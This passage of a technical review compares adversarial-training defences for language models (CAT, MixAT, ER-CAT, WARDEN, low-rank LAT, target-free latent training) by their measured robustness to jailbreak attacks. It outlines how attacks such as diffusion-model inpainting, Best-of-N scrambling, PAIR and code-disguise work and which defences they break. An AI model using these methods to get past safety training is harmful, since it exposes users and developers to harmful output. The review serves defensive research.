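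PAIR and TAP are not entirely independent tests either. Like PAP, they produce fluent requests with an innocent-sounding reason, and in these tests the same language model, Mixtral, generated the prompts for both PAP and PAIR. A model trained on PAP rewordings may have learnt to recognise their style and may still be vulnerable to prompts that look different.

*MixAT* reports results for two attacks outside the usual list. BEAST, another suffix search, never succeeded against MixAT or CAT on Zephyr or Llama3-8B. I-FSJ, an in-context attack, succeeded 8% of the time against MixAT on Llama3-8B and never against CAT or LAT.

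The method may also be overfitted to the test, because the team made most of its design choices on Zephyr and compared values of α on the same 40 requests that it used for the main results. The good results on the larger Qwen models and the test on 240 requests make this less of a concern.

### Tests by other groups

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested the released MixAT models on 40 HarmBench requests, using direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. On Zephyr, the attacks succeeded an average of 1.25% of the time against MixAT, compared with 5% against the released CAT model and 7.5% against a retrained one. GCG never succeeded against MixAT.

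The results for Llama3-8B were less favourable. GCG succeeded 12.5% of the time against MixAT, 2.5% against the released CAT model and 22.5% against the retrained one. It succeeded only 10% of the time against the untrained model, so this test gives no evidence that MixAT protects Llama3-8B from suffixes. The test also leaves out PAP, PAIR and TAP, the attacks where MixAT has its main advantage over CAT.

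Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, using 100 requests from another benchmark, JailbreakBench. They attacked the released models trained with MixAT plus GCG, which should be the most robust. Their strongest attack, inpainting, uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text. The attacker gives this model a harmful reply, and it writes prompts that could have come before it. Another attack, Best-of-N, tries 1,000 randomly scrambled versions of each request.

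| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Direct request, 1,000 samples | Inpainting | At least one | XSTest answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama3-8B** | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
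| MixAT with GCG | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |

PAIR's success rate against MixAT stays low on new requests. But inpainting breaks about three quarters of the requests on both models, compared with an at-least-one ASR of 15% and 5% in the original tests. The number of attempts alone doesn't explain this difference, since MixAT withstood a thousand scrambled versions and a thousand repetitions of the plain request. The content or variety of the inpainted prompts must matter too.

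MixAT still has a lower at-least-one ASR than CAT, by 11 points on Llama3-8B and 18 on Qwen2.5-14B. The 11-point gap could plausibly be chance, but the 18-point gap is less likely to be. The GCG examples made no visible difference to suffix attacks on Llama3-8B, where GCG succeeded 4% of the time against both methods. On Qwen2.5-14B, MixAT also refused considerably more harmless requests than CAT.

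This comparison has problems too. Hu and colleagues propose a rival method that trains on prompts from the same kind of diffusion model as their strongest attack, so this time the overlap between training and testing favours their method. Two of them also co-wrote the CAT paper. Their version of CAT uses a KL penalty, no loss cut-offs and a practically unlimited radius, so its results may not apply to the original. Their XSTest scoring must differ from that in *MixAT*, because Llama3-8B without adversarial training answered 98% of the harmless requests there and only 66% here.

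Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT fails against inpainting because it relies on attacks fitted to one model, such as GCG. Its suffixes and embedding shifts are fitted this way, but its PAP rewordings don't depend on the target model. A simpler explanation is that PAP's 40 persuasion strategies cover only a small part of the ways to reword a request.

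## Can continuous training be improved without discrete attacks?

Several changes reduce the compute continuous training needs or make the trained model more robust, without adding discrete attacks. Most of the measured gains are against suffix attacks, which CAT already resists fairly well. The evidence on rewording attacks, CAT's main weakness, is more limited and less consistent.

### Why shifted embeddings should help against text

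CAT works against suffixes even though it trains on vectors that match no text and no suffix lies inside the set of shifts it trains on. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation for a system simple enough to analyse mathematically. It starts from the system in Fu and colleagues' theorem about short suffixes, a linear attention layer that infers a rule yᵢ = w·xᵢ from N examples in its prompt and applies it to a new vector. Fu and Wang add an embedding matrix E, learnt in training, that converts each xᵢ to Exᵢ before it reaches the attention layer.

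With this matrix in place, an attacker can shift either the embeddings or the inputs. The training attack shifts the embeddings of all N examples by at most ε, and the test attack shifts the last M inputs by at most ρ before the model embeds them:

$$\text{training: } E x_i + \delta_i,\;\; \lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \text{test: } E(x_i+\delta_i),\;\; \lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\rho$$

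Both attacks try to maximise the squared error of the prediction, and neither changes the labels or the new vector. For a model trained against the embedding attack, Fu and Wang bound the error under the input attack by

$$O\!\left(\Big(1+\frac{M\rho^2}{N^2}\Big)\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

The singular values σ₁ to σ_d of the trained matrix E measure how much it stretches vectors in d different directions. Longer or larger test attacks raise the bound, and a larger training radius ε lowers it. In this system, training on shifted embeddings therefore limits the damage from altered inputs.

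The simplest case makes the mechanism visible. Suppose each input is a single number with variance 1, so that E is just a multiplier s, and the prompt contains many examples. The solution that Fu and Wang derive then reduces to

$$\hat y \approx \frac{s^2}{s^2+\varepsilon^2}\; w\,x$$

where x is the new input and wx the right answer. With s = 1, the model predicts the right answer at ε = 0, half of it at ε = 1 and a tenth of it at ε = 3. An attacker who alters the examples changes the prediction through the same factor, so the attacker's influence also falls to a half and then a tenth. The model becomes robust by relying less on its examples, and its ordinary predictions shrink along with the attacks.

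As ε grows without limit, the model predicts zero for every input. No attack can change that prediction, but the model is useless, like a chatbot that refuses every request. The bound doesn't penalise this, because its constant term covers the error of always predicting zero. So the theorem gives a reason why continuous training makes a model robust, but not why the model should stay useful.

The formula depends only on the ratio of ε to s, so larger embeddings could cancel the effect of a larger radius. The general bound has the same property, since doubling ε and every singular value leaves the fraction unchanged. Fu and Wang state the bound in terms of the matrix at the end of training, but don't show how that matrix changes with ε.

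The simplified system also avoids the main difficulty with real suffixes, which add vectors at new positions that no radius covers. In the simplified system, an input shift of size ρ becomes an embedding shift of at most σ_max ρ, where σ_max is the largest singular value of the embedding matrix. Once ε is that large, the training attack includes every possible test attack. Fu and Wang point out that a real embedding table is also a matrix multiplication if each token is written as a vector of zeros with a single 1. That makes their embedding step realistic, but swapping one token for another still moves an embedding much further than the 5% or so that CAT usually allows.

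Other differences are the single layer, the linear attention and the regression task, in which an attacker wants any wrong number rather than a particular harmful reply. Fu and Wang also analyse a model that minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss, as Fu and colleagues did. The theory makes it plausible that robustness carries over from embeddings to inputs, but the evidence that it carries over to real suffixes still comes from experiments.

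### Evening out the embedding matrix

The bound suggests that CAT could be improved by making the singular values of the embedding matrix more similar. The bound is lower when they are similar, because large singular values increase the numerator and a small σ_min reduces the denominator. With ε = 1 and singular values of 2 and 2, the fraction is 32/17, or about 1.9. With values of 1 and 3, which have the same average, it is 82/2 = 41.

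Fu and Wang therefore add a penalty on the spread of the singular values and call the result ER-CAT (embedding-regularised CAT):

$$L_{\text{ER-CAT}} = L_{\text{CAT}} + \mu \sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma\big)^2$$

Here σ̄ is the average singular value and μ sets the strength of the penalty. The attack stays the same as in CAT.

Fu and Wang trained six models with both methods and tested them on 100 harmful requests, half from HarmBench and half from an older benchmark, AdvBench. They used six attacks. Four search for suffixes: GCG, BEAST, GCQ and Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN, which is different from the genetic algorithm of the same name. The other two are DeepInception and PAIR. They sent each attack prompt five times and averaged the results. To measure usefulness, they had a language model compare each model's answers with those of an OpenAI model from 2022, correcting for length.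 The table gives the results for CAT and then ER-CAT.

| Model | Average ASR, six attacks | PAIR | Win rate before training | Win rate after CAT → ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 7.6% → 10.9% | 7.8% → 16.0% | 76.9% | 36.7% → 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9% → 5.8% | 12.2% → 16.2% | 91.0% | 15.8% → 29.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 12.4% → 5.7% | 13.4% → 4.6% | 86.7% | 67.5% → 65.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.1% → 2.5% | 5.0% → 3.8% | 86.0% | 45.7% → 29.7% |
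| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% → 9.0% | 15.2% → 13.6% | 91.1% | 77.1% → 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 6.1% → 6.3% | 4.4% → 3.6% | 64.0% | 41.8% → 40.4% |

Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT balances robustness and usefulness better. The results on Vicuna and Mistral support this, because both models became much more useful and only somewhat less robust. On Llama 2, attacks succeeded less than half as often, and usefulness stayed almost the same. Qwen2.5 improved in the same way but by less. The results on Gemma differed little. Llama 3.1 got worse, since its win rate fell 16 points and its average ASR didn't improve.

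It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the penalty. Fu and Wang gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.5 in CAT and 0.1 in ER-CAT. A lower weight on its own should make a model more useful and less robust, which is the pattern on Vicuna and Mistral. The comparison doesn't include a run with the lower weight and no penalty, which would separate the effects of the two changes.

They varied μ between 0.2 and 1.0 on Vicuna and Qwen2.5, and neither robustness nor usefulness followed a clear trend. They suggest that the AdamW optimiser evens out the effect because it rescales gradients. But AdamW rescales the combined gradient, so a larger μ should still increase the penalty's influence relative to the other losses, unless the penalty already dominates the updates to the embedding matrix or hardly affects them.

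ER-CAT aims for a better model at nearly the same compute. It added between 87 and 203 seconds to each run, or 9% to 36% of CAT's training time. (The CAT runs on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models took only 13 to 17 minutes, far less than the runs in *MixAT*.)

The tests include PAIR, which rewords requests, but it seems to have been a weak attack here. It succeeded against plain CAT at most 15.2% of the time, compared with 55% to 72.5% against the retrained CAT models in *MixAT*. The models differ, and the tests here average over five attempts, which gives a lower figure than counting a request as broken if any attempt works. With ER-CAT, PAIR's success rate fell on four models and rose on two, doubling on Vicuna, so the penalty does not reliably help against rewordings.

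### Giving harder examples more weight

CAT minimises the average loss over its harmful examples. The average can be low even if the attack still succeeds on a few examples, which a real attacker will look for. Zhang and colleagues address this with WARDEN, which gives the examples with the highest losses more weight in the update. It generates the same continuous attacks as the method it builds on.

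WARDEN chooses the weights as an adversary would. For a batch of n examples with losses L₁ to L_n, it looks for the weights that make the weighted loss as high as possible without departing too far from equal weights. An f-divergence measures that departure. This is a family of measures of the difference between two probability distributions, and WARDEN uses its best-known member, the KL divergence. If γ is the largest departure allowed, the worst case has a convenient form:

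$$L_{\text{WARDEN}} = \min_{\tau\ge\kappa}\left\{(\tau-\kappa)\,\gamma + \tau\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/\tau}\Big)\right\}$$

The constant κ keeps the calculation stable, and the number τ controls how unequal the weights are. The gradient of this loss gives example i the weight

$$q_i=\frac{e^{L_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{L_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5. Ordinary averaging gives each a weight of 25%. With τ = 20, the example with a loss of 5 gets 29%, and with τ = 2 it gets 71%.

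One version of WARDEN solves for the best τ at every update, which is quick because τ is a single number. Another learns τ gradually along with the model's weights. Zhang and colleagues tested both versions on CAT and CAPO, but only the learnt one on MixAT. The table gives the average success rate of four attacks (direct requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG) on 40 HarmBench requests, and the share of the 40 Harmless requests that each model answered. The CAT and CAPO baselines are retrained, while the MixAT baselines are the released models.

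| Model and base method | ASR: base | ASR: learnt τ | ASR: solved τ | Harmless: base | Harmless: learnt τ | Harmless: solved τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5% | 3.9% | 6.3% | 90% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 19.8% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 55% | 47.5% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.3% | 0% | – | 97.5% | 100% | – |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10% | 5.6% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
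| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 38.6% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 10.6% | 7.8% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAPO | 0% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama3-8B, CAT | 6.3% | 0% | 4.5% | 100% | 65% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B, MixAT | 3.1% | 1.3% | – | 90% | 100% | – |

Solving for τ helped CAPO on Mistral the most, halving the average success rate. With plain CAPO, Mistral complied with 67.5% of direct harmful requests, and WARDEN reduced that to 32.5%. CAPO sets its target relative to the original model, so it works badly on a model that already complied with most harmful requests. WARDEN concentrates training on the requests where the model is furthest from the target.

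Even so, CAPO with WARDEN is less robust than plain CAT on both Mistral and Zephyr. On Zephyr, it also refuses about half of the Harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues name Llama3-8B as the main case in which robustness brought over-refusal, but the share of Harmless requests answered falls further on Zephyr. A developer who can use utility data would do better with CAT on both Mistral and Zephyr.

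With CAT as the base, WARDEN lowered the average success rate in all eight comparisons, but by only 1 to 6 points. Two separate runs of plain CAT on Llama3-8B differed by 5 points in the same tests (1.3% for the released model and 6.3% for the retrained one), which is more than all but one of WARDEN's gains. The consistent reductions are some evidence of a real effect, but measuring its size would require repeated runs with different seeds.

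In a separate test with CAPO on Mistral, solving for τ gave an average attack success rate of 20.6%, while a fixed τ gave 53.6%, worse than plain CAPO. The best value of γ was around 0.1, and larger values made the model less robust. With γ = 0.1, a single example in CAPO's batch of 64 harmful examples can have at most about 10% of the weight, compared with 1.6% under equal weights. When γ is too large, WARDEN seems to train on a few unusual examples at the expense of the rest.

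WARDEN is meant to increase robustness at equal compute. It needs no extra passes through the model because it only recombines losses the base method has already computed. Zhang and colleagues describe its compute use as comparable to the baselines' but give no timings.

Zhang and colleagues did not test PAP, PAIR or TAP. Human-written jailbreaks and AutoDAN generally keep the request's wording, so these results don't cover reworded requests. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that giving more weight to hard examples does not guarantee robustness to attacks that differ substantially from those in training. All of CAT's examples stay close to the original wording, and WARDEN can't add examples that CAT's attack doesn't produce.

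### Fewer attack steps

A developer can also save compute by taking fewer attack steps. Xhonneux and colleagues tried a one-step version of CAPO on Gemma. It used a quarter of the passes and still lowered GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points.

A single step works well if the model's response is nearly linear within the ball of permitted shifts. The gradient at the centre then points towards the most harmful shift, and further steps would change little. But training can make the response more curved. The gradient at the centre may then lead to a harmless shift while harmful ones remain elsewhere in the ball. When this happens, one-step attacks fail and the training loss stays low, but an attack with more steps succeeds. Computer vision researchers call this catastrophic overfitting, and in image classifiers it can start suddenly after training has gone well for some time.

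The Gemma run probably avoided this problem, because GCG mostly failed even with hundreds of steps. But one run on a small model can't show how often the problem would occur with other models, larger radii or longer training. A developer could check for it by periodically running the ten-step embedding attack on the model, which takes very little compute.

Training time would fall proportionally less than the number of passes. In *MixAT*, the continuous attack took up roughly 17% to 43% of the training time, depending on the model, so removing nine of its ten steps would shorten a run by about 15% to 39%. This change has not been shown to improve robustness, and the GCG result doesn't show how a model trained with one step would handle rewordings.

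### Smaller updates and a smaller model to attack

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, reduce the compute used by both the attack and the model update in LAT. They estimate that an eight-step attack accounts for about two thirds of LAT's arithmetic. Reducing the update's compute can therefore cut the total by at most about a third, and any larger reduction has to come partly from the attack.

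They worked with text classifiers instead of chatbots. Each model assigns a text to one of two classes, such as positive or negative film reviews, and an attack succeeds if it changes a correct answer to a wrong one. The models are versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, an older family of open models.

For the update, He and colleagues freeze the whole model and train a small correction at a single layer. It replaces an activation h with

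$$h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix R selects 64 directions in activation space. The correction replaces only the part of h along those directions, and it computes the new part from h with the learnt matrix W and vector b. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, this means training roughly half a million parameters, or 0.0066% of the total.

How well the correction works depends heavily on which tokens and layers it covers. Correcting only the last token, where the classifier takes its answer, is not enough because attention carries disturbances from earlier tokens to the last one in the next layer. On Pythia, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered only the last token, and 26% when it covered the last 20. The correction also worked poorly near the end of the network, probably because the disturbance had already spread through many layers.

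For the attack, they compute the shift on a smaller copy of the model, which they call a surrogate, and then apply it to the full model. They make the copy by removing a quarter of the neurons in the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two thirds of a language model's parameters. Each neuron gets a score:

$$s_j=\sum_{\text{texts}}\;\sum_{\text{tokens}}\left|\,a_j\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_j}\right|$$

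Here a_j is the neuron's activation and ℓ is the classification loss. A neuron scores highly if it is active and its activity affects the loss. Removing the lowest-scoring quarter of neurons cut the arithmetic per training step by about 20% on Pythia, and GCG's success rate rose from 26% to 33%.

The copy is useful only if its attacks also work on the full model, because the full model learns little from shifts that work only on the copy. Removing half of the neurons raised GCG's success rate to 89%, and removing a random quarter raised it to 95%, close to the 97% for a model with no adversarial training.

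The next table compares the combined method with the alternatives on film reviews. Each cell gives GCG's success rate, followed by the number of arithmetic operations per training step, in trillions.

| Model | R2D2 | CAT | LAT | Low-rank correction and surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58% / 3,750 | 8% / 185 | 2% / 167 | 15% / 140 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% / 331 | 35% / 76 | 10% / 66 | 26% / 39 |
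| Pythia-1.4B | 19% / 162 | 19% / 32 | 14% / 29 | 33% / 20 |

The combined method uses 16% to 41% less arithmetic than LAT, but GCG attacks succeed against it at least twice as often as against LAT on every model. It also reduced measured time per step by 12.7% to 31.8% and peak memory by 56.6% to 73.8%. The memory saving could let a developer use a smaller processor. However, the LAT baseline updates every parameter, and LAT with LoRA adapters, which Assogba and colleagues used for chatbots, would already save some of that memory.

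These tests also used a much weaker GCG attack than chatbot tests usually do, with 10 steps of 128 candidates instead of 500 steps of 512. The success rates could therefore be considerably higher under a full attack.

PasswordMatch, another classification task, is artificial and has inputs of only 12 to 20 tokens, so a 10-token suffix makes up a large part of the text. On Pythia, GCG succeeded 88% of the time against LAT and 52% against the low-rank method, which both train on continuous shifts, but only 4% against R2D2, which trains on real suffixes. He and colleagues suggest that robustness to continuous shifts carries over poorly when the suffix is about as long as the input. That can't be the whole explanation, because CAT protects chatbots from 20-token suffixes on harmful requests that are often just as short.

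He and colleagues also placed the adversarial tokens at the start of the text and near its end. On Pythia, the low-rank correction alone lowered GCG's success rate from 26% to 24% at the start and from 58% to 34% near the end. They left out rewording attacks such as PAIR because an attacker who can rewrite the whole input has more freedom than one who adds a suffix, so the results would not be comparable. It is still unknown whether the method protects a chatbot from any attack.

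### Attacks without a fixed target

CAT and targeted LAT search for a shift that makes one harmful reply likely. That reply usually complies directly, but real jailbreaks also lead models to answer in role play, computer code or another language. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* that training against such a narrow target limits what the model learns. Their method uses no target reply and searches for many shifts at once that change the model's behaviour in different ways.

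It starts with 64 random directions v₁ to v₆₄. For each direction, it adds the same shift to the activations at layer 10, at every token of a harmful prompt, and records how much the activations at layer 20 change as a result. Averaging this change over eight harmful prompts gives a vector c_k for each direction. The attack then adjusts the directions for ten steps to maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix C, whose columns are these vectors:

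$$\lVert C\rVert_* = \sum_i \sigma_i(C), \qquad C=[c_1,\dots,c_{64}]$$

The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values. For two columns of length 3, the norm is about 4.2 if they point the same way (singular values of about 4.2 and 0) and 6 if they are perpendicular (singular values of 3 and 3). Longer columns also increase the norm. So the attack favours shifts whose effects on the later layer are large and differ from one another. Because the effects are averaged over prompts, it also disfavours shifts that push different prompts in opposite directions, since their average effect is small.

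The search finds harmful outputs even though its objective doesn't measure harm, because the model refuses harmful prompts by default and a large change in its behaviour often means that it stops refusing. In one trace of the search, the share of outputs that counted as harmful rose from 17% with random directions to 72% after two steps, and then stayed between 62% and 72%. The harmful outputs also became more varied in meaning. Different directions produced direct compliance, role play, code and replies in other languages.

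Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful prompts under all of these shifts. On harmless prompts, a KL penalty keeps the shifted model's outputs close to those of the original, unshifted model. In Sheshadri and colleagues' version of LAT, the harmless conversations involve no attack, so a model could lower its loss by refusing whenever its activations look disturbed. The KL penalty raises the loss if the model does this on harmless prompts.

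Chen and colleagues trained three models and compared their method with targeted LAT and three other defences, including Hu and colleagues' method, which trains on prompts from a diffusion language model. They measured robustness with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that scores how harmful each reply is. The first three columns of results give average scores, where lower is better. These aren't comparable with success rates. CodeChameleon disguises the request as a programming task. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, and AlpacaEval compares each model's answers with those of the original model, which scores 50% by definition.

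| Model and training | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon | OR-Bench prompts refused | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 49.9 | 34.3 | 23.3 | 5.6% | 50% |
| Targeted LAT | 6.9 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 21.5% | 47.5% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 4.0 | 12.7 | 19.4 | 15.4% | 47.3% |
| Target-free | 1.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 12.5% | 48.5% |
| **Llama3-8B** | 29.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 10.0% | 50% |
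| Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 38.4% | 46.3% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 3.3 | 7.7 | 19.0 | 27.4% | 47.8% |
| Target-free | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 19.5% | 47.6% |
| **Mistral-7B** | 63.3 | 65.5 | 25.9 | 1.2% | 50% |
| Targeted LAT | 9.7 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 4.7% | 47.0% |
| Hu and colleagues' method | 7.9 | 14.1 | 21.4 | 3.3% | 48.2% |
| Target-free | 3.2 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 4.2% | 48.5% |

The target-free method beats targeted LAT on every measure in the table. Its largest advantage is against CodeChameleon, which the other defences barely affect. This is consistent with the idea that the model was trained to refuse in more situations, since some of the training shifts lead to answers in code.

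The training data may explain the low over-refusal. Chen and colleagues trained on 1,000 borderline prompts from OR-Bench, separate from the ones in the test. A model trained on such prompts should do better on the rest of the benchmark. If the other defences weren't trained on them too, the comparison favours the target-free method. A test on XSTest would be more informative because it wasn't used in training.

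Chen and colleagues also tried to show that the gain comes from variety. On Qwen2.5, they compared training with no attack, with a shift in one targeted direction, with shifts in all 512 directions from a larger search, and with shifts in the 64 most dissimilar of those. The 64 dissimilar directions worked as well as all 512, and both worked better than one. This indicates that a few dozen directions are enough. But using 64 directions instead of one increases both the number of attacks and their variety, and the experiment didn't include 64 similar directions to separate the two effects. In a further test, robustness also improved as the number of directions rose from 16 to 64.

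The compute required depends on how it is measured, as it does for CAT. Chen and colleagues count 20 passes for a ten-step search that yields 64 directions, or about 0.3 passes per direction, compared with 20 for targeted LAT. But each of those passes processes all 64 directions together and needs about 64 times as much memory for activations. Their timings are more informative. Finding one direction takes 0.012 seconds, so finding all 64 takes about 0.77 seconds, close to the 0.85 seconds targeted LAT needs for a single attack. The search therefore provides more robustness for about the same attack time, if the processor has enough memory.

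TAP is the only attack in these tests that repeatedly rewrites the request in fluent prose. The target-free method lowers TAP's average score by 20% to 42% compared with targeted LAT, but by only 1 to 3 points compared with Hu and colleagues' method, which gets its variety from real text. The tests did not include PAP, PAIR or the inpainting attack that succeeded on about three quarters of requests against MixAT. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that adding shifts to activations explores only straight-line directions around the model's normal states, and that real jailbreaks probably reach states that no such shift can produce.
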